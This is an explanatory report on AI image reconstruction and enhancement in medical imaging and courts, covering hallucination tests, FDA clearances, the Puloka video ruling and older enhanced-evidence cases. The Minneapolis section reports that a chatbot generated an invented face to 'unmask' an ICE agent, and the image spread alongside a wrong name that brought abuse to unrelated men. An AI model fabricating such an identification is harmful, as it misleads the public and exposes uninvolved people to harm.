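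A third kind of test measures whether a radiologist or a model observer can do a particular task with the images, usually finding a lesion. A model observer is a program that rates how likely an image is to contain a specified target. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes such a test for developers. The test's phantom holds four disks, from 3 mm wide with a contrast of 14 Hounsfield units (HU) to 10 mm wide with a contrast of 3 HU. On this scale of density, water is 0 and air is -1,000, so the disks barely differ from their background.

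The model observer rates images with and without a disk. Its accuracy is the probability that it rates a random image with a disk higher than a random one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can estimate how far a new method could reduce the dose by comparing the observer's accuracy on low-dose scans reconstructed with the new method to its accuracy on high-dose scans reconstructed with an older one. If the two match, the new method has made up for the lower dose on this task.

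The task is narrow, however, because the phantom has an even background and the program is given the location where the disk would be. The FDA warns that a dose reduction established this way "does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients". Tests with human readers and real anatomy are more realistic, but they too measure only what the readers have to look for, so a study of liver lesions could easily miss an extra loop of bowel.

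### Scanning for disagreement

Kc and colleagues designed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) to find errors that nobody specified in advance. It compares a restored image with a reference, usually one made by filtered back projection from a full scan, and marks where the two differ.

The software first cuts both images into small squares at matching positions. For the bowel network, the squares were 64 pixels, or about 31 mm, across. Squares of 96 pixels or more contained so much correctly restored tissue that they hid local errors, while squares of 32 pixels or less caused more false alarms.

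The software then splits each square into waves, as an MRI scanner does with the body, and groups waves of similar width whatever their direction. On a plot of spatial frequencies, each group forms a ring. For each ring, the software calculates how well the two squares agree:

FRC = Σ F₁(q) F₂*(q) / √( Σ |F₁(q)|² × Σ |F₂(q)|² )

F₁ describes the strength and position of each wave q in the reference, F₂ does the same for the restored square, and the sums run over all waves in the ring. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which makes the product positive when two waves line up. The formula multiplies matching waves, adds the products and divides by the largest total that waves of those strengths could give. Suppose a ring has two waves, with values (3, 4) in the reference. A restored square with (3, 4) scores 25/25 = 1. One with (4, -3) has the same total strength but scores (12 - 12)/25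 = 0, because its waves form a different pattern.

Agreement usually starts near 1 for the widest waves, which carry only a blurred version of the square that even a poor restoration gets right. It falls as the waves get narrower, and the narrowest carry mostly noise, which differs even between two full scans of the same patient. The useful information lies in between, so the software finds the frequency x_c at which agreement drops to a fixed level, here 0.5. It flags the square if x_c is at or below a threshold x_h, meaning that agreement dropped while the waves were still too wide.

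People have to choose the threshold. For the bowel network, the researchers consulted an FDA medical officer and marked three kinds of error in five images: plaque-like spots, false indentations and distorted shapes. The basic rule is to calculate x_c for each confirmed error and put the threshold just above the highest:

x_h = max(x_c of the confirmed errors) + ε

Here ε is a very small positive number. In practice, the researchers raised the threshold in small steps until it caught nearly all the marked errors, at 0.35 waves per millimetre. They then relaxed it to 0.33, or waves about 3 mm long, which still caught all three kinds of error. The low-resolution image could contain waves as short as about 3.8 mm, and the original could contain waves as short as about 1 mm, so a square passes if the network correctly restored slightly finer detail than its input contained. Differences in detail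 finer than 3 mm don't affect the result.

If the forward model is known, theory can be used instead of experts to identify false structures. For MRI, Kc and colleagues took a child's brain scan on which Bhadra and colleagues' null-space maps showed the false structures. They adjusted the settings until the flagged squares mostly overlapped with those structures, then applied the same settings to four other scans.

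The shares of squares flagged were as follows.

| Task | Method | Test images | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT super-resolution | Neural network | Familiar (smooth) | 451 of 12,032 (3.7%) |
| CT super-resolution | Neural network | Unfamiliar (sharp) | 787 of 12,032 (6.5%) |
| CT super-resolution | Simple interpolation | Smooth | 36.8% |
| CT super-resolution | Simple interpolation | Sharp | 39.0% |
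| MRI, nearly all data | Inverse Fourier transform | Children's brains | 2 of 196 (1.0%) |
| MRI, half the data | Inverse Fourier transform | Children's brains | 22 of 196 (11.2%) |
| MRI, a third of the data | Inverse Fourier transform | Children's brains | 60 of 196 (30.6%) |
| MRI, a third of the data | U-Net | Children's brains | 43 of 196 (21.9%) |

The familiar and unfamiliar CT images came from the same patient and differed only in a setting that makes filtered back projection smoother or sharper. The network had learned from smooth images of six other patients. Switching from smooth to sharp images raised the network's rate by three quarters. Part of the rise may come from the extra fine detail and noise in sharp images, since interpolation, which involves no training, also did slightly worse on them.

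Kc and colleagues call these percentages hallucination rates, but they count over-smoothing as hallucination. Interpolation only blends neighboring pixels, so it produces blur rather than convincing new anatomy, yet on smooth images the test flagged ten times as many squares in its output as in the network's. The increase from 1.0% to 30.6% in MRI also comes from a method with no learned prior, the plain inverse transform, which produces ghosts when data are missing. The rates measure how often local detail is wrong, and someone still has to look at the flagged squares to tell invented detail from blur.

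The researchers and the medical officer found some anomaly in nearly all the flagged MRI squares, such as a missing groove or thickened grey matter. In the CT images, they also found fatty tissue that the network had rendered as air. Radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places, so this error could affect a diagnosis. sFRC also missed visible errors, though in CT it flagged some of them in neighboring slices. The paper doesn't count true and false alarms. All the CT super-resolution results, including the five images used for tuning, come from one patient.

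A second CT network shows why the test is still useful. Its average squared error on smooth images was about half that of the first, but sFRC flagged 502 squares instead of 451. The researchers say the increase could reflect more hallucinations or more false alarms. Either way, the lower average error brought no reduction in local errors.

The result of an sFRC test also depends on its settings. In a sparse-view test of a recent method that reconstructed images from 36 angles, sFRC flagged nothing with 64-pixel squares and a threshold of 0.33. When the squares were 48 pixels and the threshold was 0.50, it flagged several regions, and the medical officer helped confirm errors in them, including bowel anomalies and false dark bands. A developer who reports that a method passed should also report how strict the test was.

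sFRC needs a reference, so it can audit a method during development but can't vet an individual patient's image. If a hospital had a full-quality scan of the patient, it wouldn't need the restored one. The audit applies to later patients only as far as their scans resemble those in the test, and the results for smooth and sharp images suggest that even a routine setting can matter.

The formula also does not detect when the network fades a lesion. For example, if a noise-free square contains one lesion on an even background and the network reduces the lesion to a tenth of its contrast, every wave shrinks by the same factor. That factor cancels in the division, so the square still scores 1. Researchers need people to look for faint lesions to find out whether they remain visible.

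### Liver metastases at reduced dose

*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product, GE HealthCare's TrueFidelity, on 44 patients whose cancer had spread to the liver. Each patient had three scans during one injection of contrast material, one at the standard radiation dose and two at an average of 54% and 36% of that dose. The researchers reconstructed every scan twice, once with TrueFidelity at its highest strength and once with the hospital's usual method, iterative reconstruction, which reduces noise without deep learning.

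Two radiologists with more than 20 years of experience searched all the images for lesions in random order, without knowing the dose or the reconstruction method. A third radiologist used the standard-dose scans and all the patients' earlier and later imaging to establish which lesions were real. This gave 348 lesions of up to 20 mm, 233 of them no larger than 10 mm. A lesion counted as found if at least one reader marked it with intermediate confidence or higher.

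| | Standard dose | 54% of dose | 36% of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the liver, iterative (HU) | 11.2 | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| Noise in the liver, deep learning (HU) | 7.0 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Small lesions found, iterative (of 233) | 185 | 130 | 102 |
| Small lesions found, deep learning (of 233) | 184 | 128 | 105 |

At the lowest dose, the deep learning images had less noise than the standard-dose iterative images (8.8 HU against 11.2 HU), but readers found only 45.1% of the small lesions in them, compared with 79.4% in the standard-dose images. Anyone judging the images by noise alone would have concluded that the hospital could cut the dose by almost two thirds. The contrast-to-noise ratio, another common measure, would have been misleading in the same way.

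The two methods performed almost equally at each dose, so most of the loss in detection came from lowering the dose. Removing noise didn't bring the missing lesions back. There is also no sign that the product invented lesions. Readers marked 20 false ones in the lowest-dose deep learning images and 24 in the iterative ones, mostly vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat. Detection fell less for lesions larger than 10 mm, from 90.4% to 87.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

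The design may favor the standard dose, because the third radiologist used the standard-dose scans to decide which lesions were real. The extra scans also came slightly later, when the liver was about 6 HU less bright, and the researchers can't exclude an effect on detection. Neither problem affects the comparison between methods at the same dose.

The same product had looked better on phantoms. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2022), 20 readers searched a model of a liver, and the same researchers' later paper cites this work as evidence of improved detection. Real livers contain vessels and fat that can hide a lesion or be mistaken for one, which may explain part of the difference.

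Other patient studies conflict on whether deep learning helps. According to Njølstad and colleagues, Corey Jensen's team detected 96.9% of 65 lesions of up to 5 mm at full dose with filtered back projection, but 72.3% at reduced dose with deep learning. Damiano Caruso's team found a benefit at standard dose, where deep learning raised the number of tiny lesions detected from 26 to 32 out of 33. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, two radiologists counted metastases in 121 patients, up to ten per patient. One counted a median of 7 with the strongest deep learning setting and 5 with iterative reconstruction. A higher count can mean more real lesions found or more false ones marked, but in ten patients both radiologists counted more with deep learning, and a third reader confirmed this.

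### What US regulators accept as evidence

The products described below reached the US market through 510(k) clearance. For this clearance, a manufacturer has to convince the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, so the comparison is with an older product, not the patient's true anatomy. Kc and colleagues report that authorizations of AI software for reconstructing and processing images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018. Their paper doesn't represent FDA policy, so it doesn't require manufacturers to use sFRC.

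The evidence behind these clearances has varied a good deal. Innolitics (2019), a website that republishes clearance records, lists a study of 60 past cases and nine radiologists for TrueFidelity. For another GE clearance, Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* lists only bench testing, with no clinical data. Philips supported its Verida scanner with a blinded study of 147 scans, in which readers scored image quality and their own confidence, according to Innolitics' *Spectral CT Verida Family*. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is a nonbinding draft of general recommendations for such submissions, and an FDA guidance agenda puts the final version on its B-list.

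For three clearances in 2026, the agency published manufacturers' summaries that give more detail. In March, the FDA (2026) cleared GE's Photonova Spectra, a scanner that uses deep learning reconstruction by default. GE measured density, sharpness and noise on phantoms, used a model observer to test the detection of faint targets, and had radiologists evaluate patient images. For a set of challenging cases, radiologists compared the learned reconstruction with filtered back projection and reported no added or removed anatomy. This comparison is a sensible check for invented anatomy, because filtered back projection contains no learned detail, but it is weaker for omissions, because noise could hide a faint lesion in the filtered back projection image too.

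In June, the FDA (2026) cleared Enhanced Boundary, a GE program that sharpens the borders between grey matter, white matter and fluid in head scans. According to the clearance summary, readers checked a range of challenging cases for hallucinations and found none. The summary doesn't give the number of cases, so the result is hard to interpret. By the rule of three used earlier for stroke scans, 30 clean cases would be compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to 10%, and 300 with up to 1%.

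SubtleHD-CT, made by Subtle Medical, enhances images from any manufacturer's scanner, and the FDA published pass criteria for it. On three phantoms, simulated lesions had to be at least as detectable as in unprocessed images, noise had to fall significantly, and densities had to stay within 5 HU. Radiologists then viewed the original and enhanced images side by side for 270 cases, rating usefulness on a five-point scale and artefacts on a three-point scale.

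The criterion for artefacts was that no image could contain one that might affect diagnosis. But the reported result is "an average of 2 or better", and the summary doesn't show how the company calculated it. If it averaged across images, the result could still be good with one dangerous artefact and 269 good scores. Unlike the liver study, none of the three summaries gives a count of real lesions found and missed.

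Subtle Medical validated the measurements on phantom images made with filtered back projection, and it warns that the product's performance is unknown on images that iterative or deep learning software has already processed. Enhanced images are stored alongside the originals, and the company tells radiologists to interpret them together.

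## State v. Puloka: AI-enhanced video excluded from a murder trial

The judge in a 2024 murder trial in Washington State did not let jurors see an AI-enhanced video, so they could not compare it with the original. Radiologists can make that comparison with an enhanced CT image.

Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, on September 26, 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, a case brief for law students, he argued that he had tried to calm a fight, had to fire in self-defense, and killed his opponent and two bystanders unintentionally. A witness filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The video had low resolution, motion blur, and blocky edges.

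The defense hired a videographer, Brian Racherbaeumer, who sharpened and enlarged the recording with the commercial program Topaz Video AI and then processed it in the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. According to KING 5's local television report, *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, he enhanced seven videos. The defense planned to show at least this one. The prosecution objected, and on March 29, 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough of King County Superior Court excluded the enhanced video.

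### How software enlarges a frame

The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* defines enhancement as any process intended to make details easier to see or interpret. Some of these processes add nothing to the image. Cropping discards the pixels outside a chosen area and leaves the rest unchanged. Brightening applies the same rule to every pixel, such as adding 20 to its value. Subtracting 20 then restores the original, unless some pixels were capped at the maximum value.

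Enlarging a frame requires values for pixels that the camera never recorded. The Topaz version had about 16 times as many pixels as the source, four times as many in each direction, so each recorded pixel became a 4-by-4 block. Ignoring blur and compression, suppose a recorded pixel is the average brightness of its block. If the pixel's value is 100, any 16 values that average 100 will fit. Each recorded pixel therefore gives one equation for 16 unknowns, so the null space has 15 dimensions.

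Nearest neighbor, the simplest way to fill the block, copies 100 into all 16 places. The result looks crude, but a viewer can see how little the camera recorded. Bilinear interpolation blends adjacent pixels, so the steps between a 100 and a 60 might be 90, 80 and 70. Bicubic interpolation blends more pixels, using a smooth curve. These formulas use only the recorded frame, and anyone who applies them with the same settings gets the same picture.

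A learned program might instead put 160 in eight places and 40 in the other eight. The average is still 100, but the block now contains a sharp edge. In *Detail Versus Fidelity*, Topaz Labs' chief executive, Eric Yang, tells Cizek that the company trains its models by shrinking good footage and having them infer the lost detail. The program draws an edge because similar blocks in the training footage contained one. In a new recording, that edge could match the real outline of a sleeve or show an object that wasn't there.

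Yang says that upscaling always generates pixels, but that the company's models differ in how freely they do it. The "high fidelity" models infer texture from the surrounding pixels without recognizing what those pixels show. The more creative models can recognize a face and alter recorded pixels to make it look natural, so the person may look slightly different. In a thread on the company's forum called *Using Topaz AI for Legal Video Work*, one user describes a refrigerator that acquired a skin texture, apparently because the software mistook small print on it for a tattoo.

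Video has one advantage over a single photograph, which is that successive frames can record different information about the same details. Suppose a, b, c and d are the brightnesses of four fine details in a row, and a camera records only the sums a + b and c + d. If the camera shifts slightly, the next frame may record b + c, which can't be calculated from the first two sums. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines several poor images of a face for this reason, and warns that most super-resolution algorithms tend to distort a person's identity. But people in a fight also move between frames, and the software has to estimate that movement. In the finished picture, an edge recovered from a neighboring frame looks the same as one the software generated from its training data.

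Making a restoration look sharp also reduces its accuracy. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defense lawyers, cites a 2024 proof that a restoration with perfectly realistic output carries at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. A single pixel shows how a factor of two can arise. If the true value is equally likely to be 40 or 160, a program that draws 100, which looks like blur, is always wrong by 60, for a squared error of 3,600. A program that must look sharp has to choose 40 or 160, and half the time it will be wrong by 120, for an average squared error of 7,200.

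### The experts' evidence

Racherbaeumer, who had worked with video since 1993, testified that Topaz added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. The defense argued that video producers generally accepted the program. Racherbaeumer acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He did not know which videos the developers had used to train the models or whether the models used generative AI, and he agreed that the algorithms were "opaque and proprietary". He also could not say whether forensic analysts used the program. *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (Expert Witness Profiler, 2024) reports that it had been on sale for about three years.

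The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, which follows the order closely, about half of his 300 court appearances over ten years were for the state or a plaintiff and about half for the defense. Fredericks testified that Topaz had increased the number of pixels roughly sixteenfold with a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed.

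The pixel count is a weaker argument than it sounds, because nearest neighbor, which Fredericks endorsed, adds exactly as many pixels when it enlarges a frame by the same amount. The important difference is whether the new pixel values come from the recording or from other people's footage.

His second point was that objects in the enhanced video did not keep the shapes and colors they had in the source. This argument from data consistency is potentially much stronger than his first, because it concerns information that the camera did record. But deblurring software is supposed to change the outline of a blurred object, so the fair test would be to blur and shrink the enhanced frame again and see whether it matched the recorded one. Neither Casebriefs nor the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, mentions such a calculation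 or names an object that changed.

Fredericks also objected that the enhanced file had lost the traces of compression. To save space, phones store some frames whole and others mainly as differences from neighboring frames. An analyst who knows how each frame was stored can examine whether a small dark shape was recorded at that moment or carried over from an earlier frame. Analysts could no longer do this with the Topaz version, though the original file still had the information.

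The program's maker shares his reservations. Yang told Cizek that the company strongly advises against forensic and medical uses, and a forum post written in the company's voice advises against "any forensic or legal application". The court's reported reasons for excluding the video don't include this advice. Yang also recalled telling the defense team not to use the software, but his memory of the case is unreliable. He thought the defense was trying to prove that the man in the video was someone else, but Puloka claimed self-defense.

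### The ruling

Washington courts judge new scientific methods by the Frye test, named after a 1923 decision by a federal appeals court in the District of Columbia. That court rejected a lie detector based on blood pressure because it lacked "standing and scientific recognition among physiological and psychological authorities", according to the opinion reprinted by Open Casebook. Under the test, whoever offers evidence from a novel technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. McCullough found that AI enhancement of trial video was novel, so Puloka had to show that it was generally accepted.

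The outcome then depended largely on whose acceptance of Topaz counted. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* points out that film-makers used it widely, so the defense might have won if film-makers were the relevant community. McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. The choice makes sense, because analysts need a picture that matches what the camera captured, and popularity among film editors is evidence only that the picture looks good.

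McCullough found that forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the Topaz method, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a standards body whose members represent law enforcement agencies, had warned about such tools. Courts had admitted other kinds of enhancement, but the defense offered no appellate decision approving AI-enhanced video and no publication supporting its use at trial.

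McCullough also found that the video did not meet Washington's Evidence Rule (ER) 702, which requires expert evidence to be reliable and to help the jury. In his view, the process did not produce a transparent and validated representation of what the camera had captured.

The last ground was ER 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. McCullough wrote that the video used opaque methods to represent what the AI model "thinks" should be shown. He expected the video to hold the jurors' attention, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and foresaw a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked, which neither side's expert could explain.

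The jury could still see the original ten seconds and the other evidence, and a second defense expert could work from the original. KING 5's *Man who killed 3 people outside Des Moines sports bar* dates the verdict to May 3, 2024. The jurors convicted Puloka on all eight charges, which FOX 13 Seattle's *Joshua 'Everybodytalksabout' Puloka sentenced to life in prison* lists as three of murder, three of manslaughter and two of assault. On June 21 he received life without parole because this was his third serious conviction under the state's three-strikes law. Resch reports that no appellate court has reversed the ruling on the video. The verdict can't be used to judge whether the details Topaz added were right, because the jurors never saw them.

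### General acceptance and accuracy

General acceptance is a substitute for knowing how often a method is wrong. It saves a judge from assessing the science, and it usually works when specialists have tested a method before adopting it. But in this case, Fredericks testified that nobody had formally tested such AI methods, and the defense had no validation tests to offer. The finding that analysts didn't accept Topaz therefore shows that its accuracy was unknown, not that it was low.

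Federal courts and many states use a different standard, named after the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision. It treats general acceptance as only one factor, alongside others such as testing, peer review and the known or potential error rate. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) propose that judges ask whether an AI tool is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that it does so consistently. They argue that a tool can be useful without being explainable, since people take aspirin without understanding it, but that its developer then needs other evidence that it works. Puloka would very probably have lost under the Daubert standard too, because he had no such evidence.

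Reproducibility, another of McCullough's criteria, is valuable in court because it lets the other side examine how a result arose. But a reproducible result can still be wrong, as when the MRI network made the same error on every rerun.

A known-answer test would be easy to arrange. Testers could stage scuffles in a parking lot, with actors holding a gun, a phone or nothing, and film them with a professional camera and an old phone side by side. They could then enhance the phone footage and count how often it showed the wrong object. Grossman and Grimm stress that errors in opposite directions can have very different consequences. In a self-defense case, adding a gun to the dead man's hand would favor the defendant and erasing one would favor the prosecution, so an overall accuracy score would not be enough.

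The choice of community is also open to question. Analysts who work for law enforcement dominate the standards body, so a defendant with a new method has to persuade people who mostly work with the other side. Image-processing researchers were a third candidate, besides analysts and film editors. They routinely compare restored images with known originals and could at least have told the court what was missing.

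Exclusion can hurt a defendant, who can't choose the camera that records the crucial moment. Jurors who watch a blurry video also fill in detail from what they expect, but they can see that it is blurry, which reminds them that they are guessing. The defense could still enlarge the video by the accepted methods, so Puloka lost only whatever true detail Topaz might have recovered beyond that. Nobody measured how much true detail Topaz recovered or how much false detail it added.

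Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested to KING 5 that such video could serve as a visual aid, like the animations that show how an accident might have happened. The defense could then have used it to argue that its version of events was possible. But unlike an animation, enhanced footage looks like a recording. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected that courts might eventually accept similar technology.

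### Tests on faces

Researchers have made measurements of this kind for face recognition, where the right answer is easy to establish. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, tested two recognition programs on low-quality images of faces and on partly hidden faces, without enhancing them. Accuracies that earlier work had put above 95% fell to as low as 65%, which leaves a lot of room for enhancement to help.

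*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) found that enhancing degraded photographs with a diffusion model raised face recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points, with the best results for blur. The researchers degraded a good photograph of a person, enhanced it, and tested whether recognition software could match it to another photograph of the same person. The result is strong evidence that generated pixels can sometimes help with identification.

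Enhancement can't restore lost information, so it must have put what remained into a form that the recognition program handles better, presumably because developers train such programs mostly on clear faces. A match also depends on the whole face, so it can succeed even if the enhancement software has added a scar that wasn't there. The researchers had also created the damage themselves, which makes it more uniform than the damage in shaky phone video of a fight at night.

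*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), however, found that AI tools that turn a face towards the camera and restore the image improve recognition only under some conditions. Images that looked better to people or scored better on restoration benchmarks did not necessarily lead to better recognition. The researchers warn agencies against applying such tools blindly to every image, and note that the tools may perform differently on surveillance and body-camera footage than on the test images.

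A newer dataset allows tests on real footage. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) pairs faces from a security camera with good photographs of the same people taken under controlled conditions, so testers can check whether an enhanced face still matches the right person. They can't use the pairs to check what someone was holding, because the photographs were taken at a different time. Testing the question in Puloka's case would still require staged scenes.

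### Minneapolis, January 2026

In January 2026, federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis, and AI-altered images of both shootings reached large audiences before anyone had checked them. A masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot the first victim, Renee Good, on January 7. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent in a still from a witness's video, and it produced a complete face. Reconstructing a face behind a mask is harder than reconstructing a blurred one because the camera records nothing of the skin the mask covers. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) cites the episode and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

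The image circulated with the name Steve Grove. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), at least two men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, then received angry messages. Neither was connected to the shooting, and news organizations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. NPR could not establish where the wrong name came from, so the false face may have made the name more believable without being its source.

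Later that month, agents shot Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Someone used AI to enhance a blurry frame from a genuine video of the shooting, and users shared the result thousands of times. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared it with the footage. The general shapes matched, but the enhanced image left out a kneeling agent's head and hands, and a man's boot looked something like a jagged rock.

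Anyone could have seen these errors without the original, but people still missed them. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026) reports that Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture on the Senate floor, and that his office later said staff hadn't realized it had been edited.

The object in Pretti's right hand was a less obvious but more dangerous ambiguity in the enhanced picture. Some people who saw the picture took the object for a weapon, but analysis of the verified footage showed that it was a phone. Officials were already disputing whether Pretti had threatened the agents. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem reportedly said he was "brandishing" a gun, while local authorities said that agents had taken his legally registered gun before they shot him.

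## Enhanced images that courts admitted, and the rules proposed since

In *State v. Hayden* (1998), the Washington Court of Appeals approved computer-enhanced photographs of bloody handprints under the Frye test of general acceptance. Many years later, a Washington court rejected Puloka's enhanced video under the same test.

### Handprints on a bed sheet

In May 1995, Dawn Fehring, a 27-year-old student, was found dead in her apartment in Kirkland, Washington. There were bloody handprints on the bed sheet. Daniel Holshue, a county fingerprint examiner, cut out five pieces of the sheet, treated them with a dye that turns the protein in blood dark blue, and rinsed them to lighten the cloth around the stains. He needed at least eight points of comparison, such as places where a ridge ends or forks, to identify someone, but the prints were still too faint to show that many.

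Holshue took the pieces to Erik Berg of the Tacoma police, who photographed them digitally and used software to filter out the colors and patterns of the fabric. In the filtered photographs, Holshue found 12 points on one fingerprint and more than 40 on a palm print. He concluded that the prints belonged to Eric Hayden, who lived in the same building, and a jury convicted Hayden of murder.

Hayden argued on appeal that forensic scientists had not generally accepted the method, but he cited no expert or literature. The court held that the process was subtractive, because it removed or reduced parts of the image and added nothing. The court contrasted this with "image restoration", which adds things that are not there, based on "preconceived ideas about what the end result should look like". That phrase fairly describes a learned prior, and the Topaz version of the Puloka video would count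 as image restoration.

The court was not quite right that subtraction adds nothing. Suppose the weave brightens every second pixel, so that a row across the edge of a ridge reads (24, 20, 54, 50) instead of (20, 20, 50, 50). A simple filter removes the part that alternates from pixel to pixel and returns (22, 22, 52, 52), which keeps the edge without the weave. But if the row has only one bright speck, (8, 0, 0, 0), the same filter returns (6, 2, -2, 2), with faint marks where the cloth was blank. The filter can also erase ridges with the same spacing as the threads, and a ridge with a piece missing could look like one that ends. Still, these errors come from a known formula rather than from other people's fingerprints, so an expert can work out where to expect them.

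The court had a better reason to trust the enhanced photographs, because the sheet still existed and the judges compared the two themselves. They could see the handprint on the cloth and found nothing in the photographs that was not also on the sheet.

The appellate judges were less careful about error rates. They accepted the trial court's finding that the technique was 100% reliable with no margin of error, which Hayden had not challenged. The opinion describes no test on prints of known origin, and Berg admitted that he had never before taken a print from fabric.

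### A bite mark and an overlay

In *State v. Swinton* (2004), the Connecticut Supreme Court reviewed two kinds of computer image from a murder trial and approved only one. Someone strangled Carla Terry in Hartford in January 1991 and left what looked like bite marks on her body. Constantine Karazulas, a forensic dentist, testified that Alfred Swinton's teeth had made the marks. A jury convicted Swinton in 2001, and he received a 60-year sentence.

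The image the court approved was an autopsy photograph that Timothy Palmbach, who headed the state's forensic science division, had enhanced with a program called Lucis. He told the jury that an ordinary photograph has about 255 levels of contrast, of which the eye can distinguish at most 32, and that Lucis brings out a range the user selects. For example, a bruise at level 120 would be hard to tell from skin at level 123. If a program stretches levels 110 to 130 over the full range from 0 to 255, the two become about 128 and 166, and the edge of the bruise, which the photograph had already recorded, becomes visible.

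Palmbach repeated the enhancement on a laptop in front of the jury and compared the result with the original. He and Karazulas had also tested Lucis on a photograph of a bite mark that Karazulas had made on his own arm. Palmbach didn't know the program's algorithm or any published error rate, and his evidence that it created no artefacts came partly from marketing papers. But he could explain each step he had taken, and the court considered that enough.

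The court also counted Karazulas's help in deciding when the image was ready for comparison as a point in the photograph's favor. His involvement is more worrying than the court acknowledged, because he had concluded in 1998, before Palmbach did any of the computer work, that the teeth were Swinton's. An expert who already has an answer may stop adjusting an image when it agrees with that answer. As with Einstein from noise, a pattern can enter through the choice of what to keep. Nothing in the opinion suggests that this happened, but it would have been safer for someone who had never seen Swinton's teeth to set the contrast.

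The second kind of image was an overlay of Swinton's teeth on the bite mark. Karazulas had molds and tracings of the teeth but no experience with Adobe Photoshop, so a chemistry professor, Gary Weddle, made the overlays while Karazulas watched for seven or eight hours. Weddle made the image of the teeth partly transparent and moved it into place. When the trial judge asked how the transparency worked, Karazulas could not explain it.

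Contrary to the prosecution's argument, an accurate photograph and an accurate picture of the teeth don't guarantee an accurate overlay, because someone has to choose the size, angle and position of one picture relative to the other. If a row of teeth is 30 mm wide and the mark is 33 mm wide, enlarging the teeth by 10% makes them fit. The body is also curved, while both pictures are flat. The two sides' dentists disagreed about the same overlays. Karazulas saw each tooth line up with a mark. Neal Riesner, testifying for the defense, saw teeth with no corresponding mark and an arch of marks wider than Swinton's teeth.

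The court adopted six factors from a legal treatise for judging whether computer-generated evidence is reliable enough to admit:

1. The field accepts the computer equipment as standard and competent, and it was in good working order.
2. Qualified people operated it.
3. They followed proper procedures for the input and output of information.
4. The software was reliable.
5. They programmed and operated the equipment correctly.
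6. The exhibit is the output in question.

These are guideposts, and a judge can give some more weight than others. The witness doesn't have to be the programmer, but must know the process well enough for the other side to cross-examine them about it. Palmbach knew enough, but Karazulas could not explain whether Weddle had followed proper procedures or whether Photoshop was suitable for the task. Swinton's lawyer therefore had nobody to question about the steps where an error could have entered. The court suggested that Weddle might have been the right witness.

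The court therefore held that the trial judge should have excluded the overlays, but it upheld the conviction because it concluded that they had done no decisive harm. Karazulas had reached the same opinion without them, and the prosecution had other evidence, including a bra found in Swinton's building and incriminating statements that several witnesses attributed to him.

*State v. Melendez* (2009) limits Connecticut's test to technology that creates evidence, as opposed to technology that merely presents it, and exempts unmodified surveillance footage. In Swinton's case, the court had been unsure how to draw that distinction, so it cautiously treated even the Lucis photograph as computer-generated.

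### DNA from the bite mark

According to the Innocence Project's *Alfred Swinton*, tests in 2014 and 2015 found male DNA that wasn't Swinton's on swabs from the bite mark. Skin cells on the bra matched neither Terry nor Swinton. A later test of scrapings from under Terry's fingernails also excluded Swinton.

Karazulas then signed an affidavit saying that he no longer believed Swinton had made the marks. The Innocence Project's *Connecticut Man Exonerated After Serving 16 Years for a 1991 Murder* (2018) adds that he acknowledged that his testimony was not based on science. By then, a 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences had found no scientific basis for identifying an individual from a bite mark, and the odontologists' accrediting board had stopped allowing such identifications.

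The Innocence Project represented Swinton, but State's Attorney Gail Hardy filed the motion to set aside his conviction, according to the organization's *With Consent of State's Attorney, Connecticut Court Vacates 2001 Murder Conviction* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that a judge ordered a new trial on June 8, 2017, and released him. The prosecution dropped the case on March 1, 2018, and Swinton received $3.6 million in compensation in 2020. The Innocence Project lists no alternative perpetrator.

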